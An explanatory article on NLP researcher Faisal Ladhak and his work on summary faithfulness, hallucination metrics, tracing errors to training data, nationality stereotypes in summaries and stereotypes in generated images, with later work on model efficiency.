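# Faisal Ladhak: research on summarization, hallucination and bias in language models

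## Who is Faisal Ladhak, and where has he worked?

Faisal Ladhak is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with programs that read and write human language. He took his doctorate at Columbia University under Kathleen McKeown, a specialist in automatic summarization. Much of his work from those years deals with machine-written summaries that contain statements the original document does not support. He later worked with Esin Durmus, a frequent co-author, and Tatsunori Hashimoto's group at Stanford University to study stereotypes in summaries and generated images, and the opinions reflected in language models' answers to survey questions. Since 2024 he has published mostly on other topics, chiefly on making language models more efficient to run and able to take in longer texts.

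A program can summarize a text extractively, by copying passages from it, or abstractively, by putting its content into new words. Abstractive summaries tend to read less stiffly, but they are more prone to errors, which copying seldom introduces. Researchers call a summary faithful when the source document supports everything in it, and they call unsupported content a hallucination. If a news article leaves out a politician's age and the summary supplies it, that is a hallucination even when the age is correct.

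Language models now write such summaries, and developers train them in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a particular task, such as news articles paired with summaries. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow written requests, and human-feedback tuning adjusts it towards answers that people have written or preferred. Any of these stages can cause a fault in a summary, and much of Ladhak's research is about finding out which stage is responsible.

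### Arlington and Amazon

The earliest entry on Ladhak's own publication list is a 2013 workshop paper on classifying cancers, *Using deep learning to enhance cancer diagnosis and classification*. He was its second author, alongside Fakoor, Nazi and Manfred Huber, and all four gave the University of Texas at Arlington as their address. The paper addresses a shortage of labeled data. A gene-expression chip yields thousands of measurements per tissue sample, up to 54,675 in the group's collection, but a hospital may have only 20 or 30 labeled samples of a given tumor. The group therefore had a program first learn useful features from unlabeled samples of other cancers, provided they came from the same type of chip.

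They compressed the measurements with principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many correlated numbers to a few. That method captures only linear relations, so they added back some randomly chosen raw measurements. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a small number of active features, and trained an ordinary classifier on its features. Across 13 data sets, the best of three versions of the network beat the better of two standard classifiers on nine, tied on two and lost on two. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because no single version won throughout and in all nine wins the standard deviation across the ten trials was larger than the gap. Still, they were learning general features from plentiful data and then adapting them to a narrow task, a very small-scale version of the pre-training and fine-tuning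 that Ladhak later examined in language models.

By September 2016 he was at Amazon, the affiliation of all six authors on a speech paper of which he was first author. A speech recognizer's raw output is often a lattice, a graph in which every path is one possible transcription and competing paths share the words they have in common. Keeping only the likeliest path is simple, but any mistake in it then carries over into whatever the system does next. Ladhak, Gandhe and colleagues, in *LATTICERNN*, fed the whole graph to a recurrent neural network instead. Such a network normally reads one word after another and carries a running state from each word to the next. Theirs moves through the graph from start to finish, and for each arc $e$ it computes

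$$h[e] = g\left(W_x^T x[e] + b + W_r^T h[p[e]]\right)$$

Here $x[e]$ is a vector for the word on the arc, $h[p[e]]$ is the state of the node the arc leaves, $W_x$, $W_r$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $g$ squeezes each result into a fixed range. Where several arcs meet, the network pools their states into one, ideally giving more weight to the likelier arcs. The last node's state represents the entire lattice, and a classifier uses it to pick the speaker's intent from 26 options, such as playing music or setting a timer.

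After training on 806,000 utterances, the network picked the wrong intent 4.21% of the time, against 4.82% for a network trained on human transcriptions and run on the recognizer's top guess. This is the 13% relative improvement given in the paper's abstract. With plain averaging at the nodes instead of weighting, the error was 4.37%. The authors also reported larger gains in more complex domains, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. Weather, which has one intent, improved by 18%, about as much as music, which has nine.

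Ladhak lists his last job before Columbia as Senior Applied Scientist at Amazon Web Services AI, part of the company's cloud-computing arm. He gives no dates for it, so it is unclear whether he was already in that unit in 2016. In a 2018 paper from the same period, *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung, Ladhak and three others placed a shared, language-independent layer in the middle of a translation system. The system could then translate between pairs of languages without going through a third, and a classifier they had built for English restaurant and shop reviews also worked on French and German ones.

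### Columbia and Stanford

Ladhak and Durmus first published together in 2019, with two papers on argument rather than summarization. Durmus was first author of both, Ladhak second, and Claire Cardie, another language researcher, third. The first paper, *Determining Relative Argument Specificity and Stance for Complex Argumentative Structures*, uses a collection of argument trees covering 741 controversial topics and 95,312 distinct claims. The trees usually have two to six levels, and each claim supports or opposes the one above it. The task was to decide which of two claims on the same branch is more specific and whether one supports the other. The further apart the claims were, the easier it was to rank them by specificity and the harder it was to tell whether they agreed.

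Their second paper of that year, *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, studied how the preceding argument affects a claim's persuasiveness. Using over 47,000 claims on the same number of topics as the first paper, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie built models to predict how much impact readers think a claim has. Models that used the preceding argument did better than those that used only the claim. Durmus is a co-author on ten of the 24 entries on Ladhak's publication list, more than any other colleague.

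His first two summarization data sets came out in 2020, and he was first author of both papers. *Exploring Content Selection in Summarization of Novel Chapters*, written with Bryan Li, Yaser Al-Onaizan and McKeown, paired chapters of novels with summaries from online study guides. News articles had been the usual test material, and novels are harder because chapters are long and study guides paraphrase and generalize heavily. The team wanted to train extractive systems, which summarize a chapter by copying sentences from it. Study guides do not show which sentences to copy, so the team devised a new measure for matching each summary sentence to the corresponding chapter sentences. Their matches gave better extracts than earlier methods did, both on automatic scores and when crowd workers evaluated them with the pyramid method, a way of scoring a summary's content that McKeown had helped to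 develop years before.

*WikiLingua*, which he wrote with Durmus, Cardie and McKeown, presents a dataset for cross-lingual summarization, where the source is in one language and the summary in another. The dataset draws on how-to guides from WikiHow in 18 languages. Matching the steps of a guide across languages would ordinarily take a translator, but WikiHow illustrates the same steps with the same pictures in each language, so he and his coauthors used the pictures to match the texts. They also trained a system that writes the foreign-language summary directly, with no separate translation step when it runs. It did significantly better than the existing methods they tested while needing less computation to run.

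This multilingual work fitted the subject of SCRIPTS, a $13.9 million program at Columbia on processing, translating and summarizing text across languages. McKeown led the program from 2017 to 2021, with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Three other SCRIPTS investigators, Marine Carpuat, Douglas Oard and Kenneth Heafield, were co-authors with Ladhak of a 2022 paper on summaries that help a reader judge whether a foreign-language document answers a query.

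While a doctoral student, he also became a visiting student researcher at Stanford, working with Hashimoto and Dan Jurafsky. On his page he describes his aim as "safe, reliable, and truthful generation systems" and his current topics as faithfulness and bias. The main faithfulness papers appeared in 2022 and 2023, as did the studies of nationality in summaries and of stereotypes in generated images, and OpinionQA, which compares language models' survey answers with those of the American public.

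His list also includes some very large collaborations, whose findings should not be credited to him personally. *On the opportunities and risks of foundation models* (2021) surveys large pre-trained models and their effects, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is a broad test suite for comparing such models on many tasks and measures. Ladhak lists both without naming authors or roles, so the list doesn't show how much he contributed to either. The GEM benchmark (2021), a shared and regularly updated set of tests for text-generating systems, has more than fifty authors in alphabetical order after the first, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed there either.

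### After the doctorate

Public records differ on what Ladhak did next. He still calls himself a Ph.D. student on his Columbia page, but the page is old, since one of its newest entries is a 2023 conference paper marked as yet to appear. McKeown's curriculum vitae lists him among her graduated students, with the year 2023 and the chip maker Nvidia as his employer. Columbia University's list of papers at the November 2024 EMNLP conference gives his affiliation as Answer.AI, an AI research company.

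Ladhak's papers suggest that he most likely worked at Amazon, then Answer.AI, then Nvidia, making the last move no later than December 2024. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), published in June 2024, lists his affiliation as Amazon, which the other records omit. This suggests that he returned to Amazon, where he had worked before, around the end of his doctorate, though a byline does not show when he did the work. By August he was publishing with Answer.AI. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024, lists him under Nvidia with a note that he did the work while at Answer.AI.

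McKeown's entry is consistent with that order, because the employer she lists for a former student isn't always the student's first. She lists Dragomir Radev, who graduated in 1999, as a professor at Yale, but according to Columbia University, he worked first at IBM and then for 16 years at the University of Michigan before joining Yale.

A web search turned up no record of Ladhak's dissertation. McKeown gives the year of Ladhak's degree but no dissertation title, and Ladhak's publication list does not include it. His latest known papers came out in 2025, and no 2026 paper or profile has turned up to confirm that he is still at Nvidia.

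### Technical work since 2024

The Amazon paper is the one nearest to his earlier concerns. In the usual form of human-feedback tuning, people compare two answers to a request, a second program called a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. But one score for a whole answer gives no hint of which words were at fault. Xu and colleagues, with Ladhak fourth of five authors, took the less preferred answer from each pair and had Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, improve it with as few changes as possible. The two versions then differ in only a few places, and the reward model can learn a score $r_t$ for each token (a word or piece of a word). An answer's overall reward is the average over its $T$ tokens:

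$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Since most tokens are the same in both versions, training mainly raises the scores of the new words and lowers those of the words they replaced. A small language model tuned this way won 51.6% of comparisons with a fixed reference model, against 46.5% for one tuned the standard way. Almost all of that gain came from the edited data, since a model trained on the edits with an ordinary whole-answer score won 51.2%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points either way. The experiment therefore does not establish that scoring individual tokens improved the answers, although the final training stage took two hours instead of four. A Claude model also judged the comparisons, and it may have favored answers that resembled Claude's own edits.

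At Answer.AI, Ladhak worked on reducing the memory that language models need for long texts. A model writing a long text stores intermediate results for every token so far, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with the text and can end up larger than the model. Adams and Ladhak (2024) released *Cold-Compress 1.0*, a toolkit for shrinking the cache, and compared several ways of doing so. Among the methods that discard tokens, the best was to discard those that had so far received the least attention from the model, at least on Llama 3. The same method did much worse on Qwen 2, which they attributed to that model having half as many separate sets of stored values. Keeping every token but storing the numbers at 4-bit precision cut the cache by 75% with very little loss on any task. Summarization still worked well with 60 to 70% of the cache removed,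 but performance at finding one particular fact in a long text fell sharply unless the method for discarding tokens took attention into account.

ModernBERT, the model that Warner and colleagues introduced, turns passages into numbers for search engines and classifiers and does not write text. It is a successor to BERT, a widely used Google model that does the same job, and it can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, up from BERT's 512. Ladhak was ninth of 14 authors, and a statement of contributions credits him and Alexis Gallagher with work on training efficiency, especially sequence packing. Texts differ in length, and the older practice was to fill out the short ones with blanks, which wasted computation. Removing the blanks leaves batches of uneven size, so the team packed texts together until each batch was over 99% full.

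The smaller of the two ModernBERT models scored 88.4 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, compared with 88.1 for the best earlier model of its class. It also processed long documents 2.65 times as fast as its nearest rival. But a competitor called GTE-en-MLM was better at finding the right long document (34.3 against 27.4) when each document was represented by a single vector and there was no extra training on long texts. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025.

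SWAN, also published in 2025, aims to help models that generate text handle longer texts. Such models often fail on texts longer than those in their training, partly because of the way they keep track of word order. Puvvada, Ladhak and nine colleagues alternated layers that have no information about position with layers that have it but cover only a window of nearby words. They also rescaled the model's attention scores while it was running. The resulting model handled texts substantially longer than any it had trained on, with no additional long-text training. The team could also convert existing models to the design with little further training.

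None of these four projects concerns stereotypes or opinions, and his last known papers on those subjects are from 2023. His work on faithfulness continued into 2024 with StorySumm, a collection of short-story summaries for testing whether people and programs can spot the false statements in them. StorySumm is the source of his Answer.AI affiliation in the Columbia list. Ladhak was the second of its six authors, and McKeown was the last.

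## How did he measure and reduce false statements in summaries?

A summary can be false because of one misplaced name. In her 2024 keynote talk, *Addressing Large Language Models that Lie*, McKeown gave an example from a boxing report. In the report, Lennox Lewis says that Wladimir Klitschko has lost some of his power and has "a chink in his armour" after losing to Tyson Fury, and that Anthony Joshua is now going after him. BART, a pre-trained model from Facebook fine-tuned here to write summaries, wrote that Joshua has the "chink in his armour". The phrase is quoted correctly and both boxers are in the article, but nothing in the article supports the words "Anthony Joshua has". McKeown calls this an intrinsic error because the model garbled material from the source. She made up a contrasting example in which the summary gives the weakness to Joe Biden, which would be an extrinsic error because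 he is not in the article.

Between 2021 and 2024, Ladhak co-wrote several papers on how to count false statements in summaries, what causes them and how to remove them.

### Copying and the control curve

A program that copied Lewis's sentences word for word would not have mixed up the boxers. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, had already observed that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences become more abstractive. A new method that appears to make summaries more faithful may therefore simply copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, set out to separate improvements in faithfulness from increases in copying. Ladhak and Durmus contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2022.

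They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. They used two data sets, one from WikiHow and the other Gigaword, which pairs about four million opening sentences of news articles with their headlines. They avoided XSum, a popular set of BBC articles, because earlier researchers had found hallucinations in almost 77% of its human-written summaries.

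To build the control curve, the team sorted the training examples by coverage, split them into four groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of BART on each group. None of the four copies had any special training in faithfulness, so they show what more copying achieves by itself. Three crowd workers then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, the model that copied least had 50.3% coverage and a faithfulness score of 71.8%, and the one that copied most had 86.9% coverage and scored 89.2%. The four models give four points on a curve $C$, and a system $s$ with faithfulness $F_s$ and coverage $k_s$ has an effective faithfulness of

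$$E_s = F_s - C(k_s)$$

A positive value means the system is more faithful than expected from how much it copies. The table gives the Gigaword results in percent, using straight lines between the four points as the curve.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART fine-tuned on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
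| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| The team's selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE training were existing methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least accurately. DAE training checks each grammatical link in a summary against the source and trains the model only on the words that pass. Both methods beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but both also copied more, and neither rose above the curve. With 200 articles, gaps of about one point are too small to show that either method is worse than plain copying, but the results give no evidence that either is better. On WikiHow, DAE training did rise above the curve, while Loss Truncation again did not.

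The selector chooses among summaries from the four control models. When the team used human judgments to choose among the four, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of only 63.6%, so a good abstractive summary was nearly always available. To automate the choice, they fine-tuned FactCC, a program that classifies summaries as supported or unsupported, on their own judgments. The selector discards any candidate that scores below a threshold and keeps the most abstractive of the rest. For an article advising patients to drink water and, in bad cases, electrolyte drinks, ordinary BART's summary recommended plenty of water, while the selector's summary used "fluids", a word that covers both and was not copied from the article.

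A stricter threshold raised faithfulness to 88.0%, but it also raised coverage to 79.9%, where faithfulness on the curve is almost the same. So the selector's advantage was clearest at moderate levels of copying. The method also needs training summaries that differ in how much they copy, and it must generate four summaries for each one it outputs.

### What automatic metrics respond to

FactCC and DAE can also serve as reference-free metrics, which score a summary against its source without needing a human-written summary. They are much cheaper than human judges. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) asked whether such metrics detect quality or a simpler feature that usually accompanies it. Durmus and Ladhak were again equal contributors. They call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in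 one collection of texts but not in another. For example, if a test collection held only professional prose and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker would seem to measure conversation quality very well.

For summaries, the team suspected that the automatic scores reflected density, the average length of the passages a summary copies. Using human ratings of 16 summarization systems, they found that DAE's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings and 0.76 with density. FactCC's correlations were 0.36 and 0.59. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

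The weakness matters most when a developer is choosing between two good systems. Across all pairs of systems, comparing density identified the more faithful one 81% of the time, compared with 80% for DAE and 79% for FactCC. Among systems that were both faithful and abstractive, and so had similar densities, the accuracy of all three measures fell to between 38% and 40%, which is worse than chance. Metrics for dialogue had a similar problem with the length of a reply and its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds the text. Neither feature reflects what the other speaker has just said, yet on one of three dialogue datasets, a simple combination of the two matched human ratings better than every trained metric did.

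Since copied text really is more likely to be faithful, a correlation with density doesn't prove that a metric depends on it, and the authors say only that it may. Their attempt at a repair is better evidence. They trained a network to judge faithfulness while a second component tried to predict density from the same internal representation. The shared part of the network learned to minimize

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} - \lambda L_{\text{density}}$$

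where each $L$ is a prediction error and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The minus sign rewards the network for making density hard to predict. Accuracy on the faithful, abstractive systems rose to 59%, against 28% for the same network without the second component, and accuracy over all pairs reached 85%. Hiding density clearly helped, though 59% is still not much better than guessing.

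Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, doubt that any such fix can be enough. They show that using a reference-free metric is equivalent to using one text generator to evaluate another. The metric is therefore biased toward models similar to its own and can give lower scores to better text, including text written by people. They recommend using these metrics to diagnose a model's behavior, not to measure progress. On that view, the adversarial training removed one shortcut but didn't solve the underlying problem.

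### Tracing errors to the training data

A model trained on summaries that contain false statements will learn to produce false statements. Deleting the bad examples can fix this, but someone first has to find them among hundreds of thousands. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) proposed a way to find them using a handful of corrected mistakes.

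Existing methods such as TracIn start from a bad output and look for training examples that made it more likely. They compare gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's weights, and flag training examples that push in a similar direction to the bad output. Ladhak and his co-authors objected that gradients give only a local and often inaccurate approximation of an example's effect. They also argued that making a wrong sentence less likely does not make the right one more likely, because the model could write countless other sentences instead.

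Their method starts with a person who corrects a few bad summaries, changing as little as possible. One copy of the model then trains briefly on the corrected versions and another on the uncorrected ones. Every example in the original training set, with document $x'$ and summary $y'$, gets the score

$$S(x', y') = \ell(x', y'; \theta_{\text{corrected}}) - \ell(x', y'; \theta_{\text{uncorrected}})$$

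where $\ell$ measures how badly a model predicts the summary and $\theta$ stands for the weights of each copy. A high score means that the example has become harder to predict for the model that learned the correction, so it probably teaches the mistake. A classifier then learns from the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples what bad data look like, and ranks the full set.

In a first test, the team planted errors in XSum. For example, they changed "England" to "China" in some summaries, so that a report on England reaching the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup had a summary about China. Each of four such swaps affected about 1% of the data or less. With five corrected outputs per swap, the method found the planted examples with a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A keyword search scored 0.13 and TracIn 0.03. On one swap, TracIn improved from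 0.02 to 0.87 when the team gave it the corrected outputs and the classifier. Its low score was therefore due more to the lack of a correct answer to compare with than to its use of gradients.

To test the method on real errors, the team used *New York Times* articles and looked for summaries that named people absent from the article. They corrected 20 summaries, removed the 50,000 training examples that ranked worst and retrained the model. The share of summaries with such a name fell from 18.1% to 5.2%, a reduction of about 70%. This took about twice as many deletions as a filter that looked for the names directly, and the summaries' word overlap with the human-written ones dropped slightly. Removing only 20,000 examples reduced the share by 34%. The automatic check covers only one kind of error, so it would not flag the sentence about Joshua's armour, because the article names both boxers.

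On E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions written from structured data, five corrected outputs were enough to cut semantic errors by 55%, from 6.1% to 2.8%. TracIn cut them by 16%, and other researchers' hand-written rules cut them by 76%. Deleting data can only reduce errors that the data cause, and the authors accept that some errors may come from false patterns the model picked up in other ways.

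A related method adds bad examples to the training data instead of deleting them. In *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*, Wang, Ladhak and two co-authors (2022) trained a model to write a fake document based on a genuine summary, then summarized the fake document. The resulting summary resembles a summary of the real document but contains claims that the real document doesn't support. A summarizer trained on both kinds of summary, labeled by type, can then produce faithful ones on request. The method improved faithfulness on all three data sets they tried, with no loss of informativeness.

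### Is news summarization solved?

By 2023, large language models could summarize an article on request without being fine-tuned on summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared ten of these models on 100 articles from XSum and 100 from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Zhang and Ladhak contributed equally to the paper.

Instruction tuning mattered more than size. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the largest GPT-3 model without instruction tuning, which had 175 billion adjustable weights, scored 0.76 out of 1 for faithfulness. An instruction-tuned version about 500 times smaller scored 0.88, and the largest instruction-tuned model, Instruct Davinci, scored 0.99. The team had to infer from OpenAI's model names how the company had trained the instruction-tuned models, so this was not a controlled experiment.

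Crowd workers gave the human-written summaries that came with the XSum data a faithfulness score of just 0.37, lower than almost every model's. Researchers had been training systems on these summaries and treating them as the standard of human performance, so they had underrated both people and fine-tuned models. When the team put five of the XSum summaries in Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, its faithfulness on XSum fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

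For a fairer comparison, the team paid six freelance writers $4 an article for new summaries of 100 articles. Annotators preferred the writers and Instruct Davinci about equally often, but hardly agreed with one another on individual pairs. In a separate check, Instruct Davinci scored 0.98 for faithfulness and the writers scored 0.93. But the passages the model copied averaged 12 words, compared with two for the writers, and *Faithful or Extractive?* had shown that copying more can by itself produce a lead like that.

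Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field may have "reached the limit of single document news summarization". McKeown, their co-author, went further on a slide in her keynote and declared the problem solved, though only for news. In the same talk, she reported that writers who judged summaries of their own unpublished stories rated only 44% of GPT-4's as fully faithful.

### Short stories and disputed claims

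In *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah and Ladhak, who contributed equally, and their colleagues examined stories more closely. They collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries. The errors can be easy to miss. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then calls her a Karen, but in the summary one man does both.

The number of errors found depended heavily on who checked the summaries. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of them, freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, and the authors passed 45%. This casts some doubt on the near-perfect news scores, which also came from Mechanical Turk. But workers there had given the XSum summaries much lower scores, so they can evidently spot errors in short, factual articles.

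The team then combined three checks: freelancers read the summaries sentence by sentence, the authors read them, and other freelancers read them with a list of possible errors from GPT-4. The first group of freelancers had agreed with each other almost perfectly and judged 63.5% of the summaries faithful. After the team merged the valid errors from all three checks, only 37.5% still counted as faithful.

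Automatic metrics did poorly against these labels. The team used balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries that a metric classifies correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. No metric scored above 70%. The best metric on the full collection, which used GPT-4 to check each summary claim by claim, scored 65%.

Some of the disputed statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false, though. In one story a beam of light lifts the narrator into the night sky, where there are strange figures, and a summary calls it an alien abduction. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined the StorySumm summaries in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, a study from McKeown's group without Ladhak. They found that most of the sentences labeled unfaithful were also open to interpretation. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite any claim that was ambiguous or wrong, and used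 the edits to measure how far the claim was from being clearly supported. All three annotators agreed on 57% of the rewritten claims, compared with 36% of the originals. Summaries by graduate students caused about as much disagreement as those by models.

The 62.5% of summaries that the StorySumm team counted as unfaithful therefore contain both plain mistakes and readings that a reasonable person might defend. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, who worked on meeting summaries in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), would set ambiguous cases aside before scoring. Rewriting has the advantage of keeping these cases in the evaluation, but annotators still disagreed on more than four in ten claims afterward.

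### Newer models

The models in Ladhak's studies are now several generations old, but later ones still make unsupported statements. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates depend on the judge, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the software company Vectara, reports that both specialized detectors and language models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. Length can also distort faithfulness scores, much as copying did. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that the scores fall as summaries get longer, so a very short, unhelpful summary can score well. To correct for this, it averages faithfulness with completeness.

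*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, disputes the idea that summarization is solved and cites the 2023 news benchmark among the work behind that idea. It compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Without knowing which was which, human raters ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. They rated the human summaries higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT's and Claude's higher on coherence. The five models favored the human summaries even more strongly when they acted as judges, with each model's verdicts on its own summaries excluded.

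These results don't contradict McKeown's claim about news, since the material included very long documents, sets of several documents and European Union law in 24 languages. The models' developers have also released stronger ones since. Liu and colleagues compared claims with outside sources, so a true statement that is missing from the document counts in a summary's favor, whereas Ladhak and his co-authors would call it a hallucination. When Liu and colleagues checked against the document alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average on only one of the five data sets, which contained science news in which the writers had added explanations for general readers.

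## How do a model's stereotypes reach its summaries and images?

Ladhak and his colleagues gave BART an article that describes Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris. BART's summary called Lee one of South Korea's best-known writers. This is a hallucination because it contradicts the article, and it follows a stereotype about who has a Korean-sounding name. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried to trace such errors to associations that the model had learned in pre-training, before it was trained to summarize. Ladhak was the first of seven authors, and the paper appeared at the EACL conference in May 2023.

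The Lee article is an imperfect example because it also mentions an interest in Confucian culture, which could have suggested Korea as easily as the name did. The main experiment avoids this problem by changing only the name.

### Swapping names

The team collected Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities and used the opening paragraphs as texts to summarize. They then replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest of the text, including the stated nationality, unchanged. For instance, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, still described as a five-time French 100 metres champion from France. In BART's summary, he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The team counted an error whenever a summary gave the country associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

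*Bias in News Summarization* (2023) points out that with ordinary articles, it is hard to separate bias the summarizer adds from bias already in the article. Here the biographies are identical except for the name, so the name must cause the error.

The team first tested a version of BART fine-tuned on XSum, a BBC collection whose own summaries are often unfaithful. Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese names led to the error in about a third of summaries, compared with about 16% for Chinese names and under 5% for names from each country in the Americas. The rate also depended on the biography. French names led to the error for 5% of American biographies and 51% of Japanese ones.

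BART might have memorized details about these people, since pre-training data usually include Wikipedia. The team therefore repeated the test with names from other sources. The error rates were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, against 4% for German and 2% for French, and the team concluded that memorization was not the cause. The Chinese result supports this conclusion, but the Vietnamese one may not count as new evidence. Its figures match those of the main experiment exactly for every country, which suggests that the same results were reported twice. In the main experiment, German and French names had caused the error about 12% and 18% of the time, so memorization of well-known people may have contributed to those rates.

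The team measured intrinsic bias, the association in the pre-trained model itself, by giving BART a name followed by "is a citizen of" and a blank, then checking whether the right country scored highest. It did for 92% of Vietnamese names and 89% of Japanese names, but for an average of only 14% of names from the Americas. Countries whose names BART matched to the right country more often also tended to have more errors in the summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical orderings).

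That correlation does not explain why some names have such a strong effect. The authors suggest that pre-training text may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways, but they also offer explanations that don't involve stereotypes. Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each associated mainly with one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Some groups of names may also be easier to recognize from their spelling.

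### What fine-tuning can change

The team compared BART with PEGASUS, another summarizer fine-tuned on XSum, and tried two lighter ways of fine-tuning BART. One trains only small added layers, called adapters, and the other trains only the model's last layer. The table gives the percentage of summaries with the wrong nationality, and its bottom row gives the average length, in words or pieces of words, of the passages each model copied.

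| Origin of inserted name | BART, ordinary fine-tuning | BART, adapters | BART, last layer only | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Europe | 13.1 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Asia | 27.1 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| *Length copied* | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

PEGASUS copied the most and made the fewest errors, and Ladhak and his coauthors concluded that more abstractive models pass on more of the bias. But PEGASUS also had weaker associations between names and countries to begin with, which may explain some of the difference. Copying can't be the whole explanation either, because adapters cut BART's overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7% even though the model copied slightly less than before.

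Asian names caused the most errors in both models, and European names came second whichever way the team fine-tuned BART. The authors describe the distribution across regions as unchanged, but although that order held, the proportions shifted. Asian names caused about twice as many errors as European ones under ordinary fine-tuning, and nearly four times as many when the team changed only the last layer. When the team fine-tuned BART on cleaner news collections, error rates fell to single figures for every country but still correlated closely with intrinsic bias (0.91 and 0.94).

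Plausibly, a model learns from XSum to add facts that are missing from the article, and its pre-training determines which facts it adds. If so, better fine-tuning data would reduce these additions but would not change the associations behind them. Ladhak and colleagues therefore called for research on reducing bias during pre-training.

Reducing bias in the pre-trained model may not be enough. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced the intrinsic bias of pre-trained models and then fine-tuned them for two classification tasks. This did little to make the classifiers less discriminatory, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained the remaining disparities better than bias in the pre-trained models did. The result may not carry over to summaries, because classifiers choose among fixed labels and cannot invent a birthplace. But Steed, Panda and colleagues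 altered the pre-trained models directly, which the nationality study did not do.

A recent text model shows a pattern for gender rather like the one for nationality. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. They asked each copy to write about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. Every stage after pre-training raised the odds that the character would be a woman, eventually to about three times the original model's odds, but the occupational stereotypes persisted.

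### Stereotypes in generated images

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) mainly examined Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Ladhak was fourth of ten authors and one of five who contributed equally. The preprint came out in 2022, before the nationality paper's conference, so the image study was not a sequel to the work on names. OpinionQA, the study of language models' survey answers, appeared within months of both. The image paper was published in 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

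The team generated 100 images for each prompt, which was "A photo of the face of" followed by a description. Ten of the descriptions were phrases such as "an attractive person", "a poor person", "a thug" and "a terrorist". None of the ten mentioned race, but in the images the poor people and thugs had dark skin, the terrorists had brown faces and beards, and the attractive people had features such as pale skin and blue eyes.

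For ten occupations, the team compared the images with US labor statistics. They were looking for stereotype amplification, which here means a stronger link between a group and a job than exists in the workforce. No person sorted the faces. The team used CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors in a shared space and that Stable Diffusion itself relies on. They averaged CLIP's vectors for photographs of people who had identified themselves as white, Black or Asian, and gave each generated face $x$ the label of the nearest average:

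$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_{g}\ \cos\left(v(x), \bar{v}_g\right)$$

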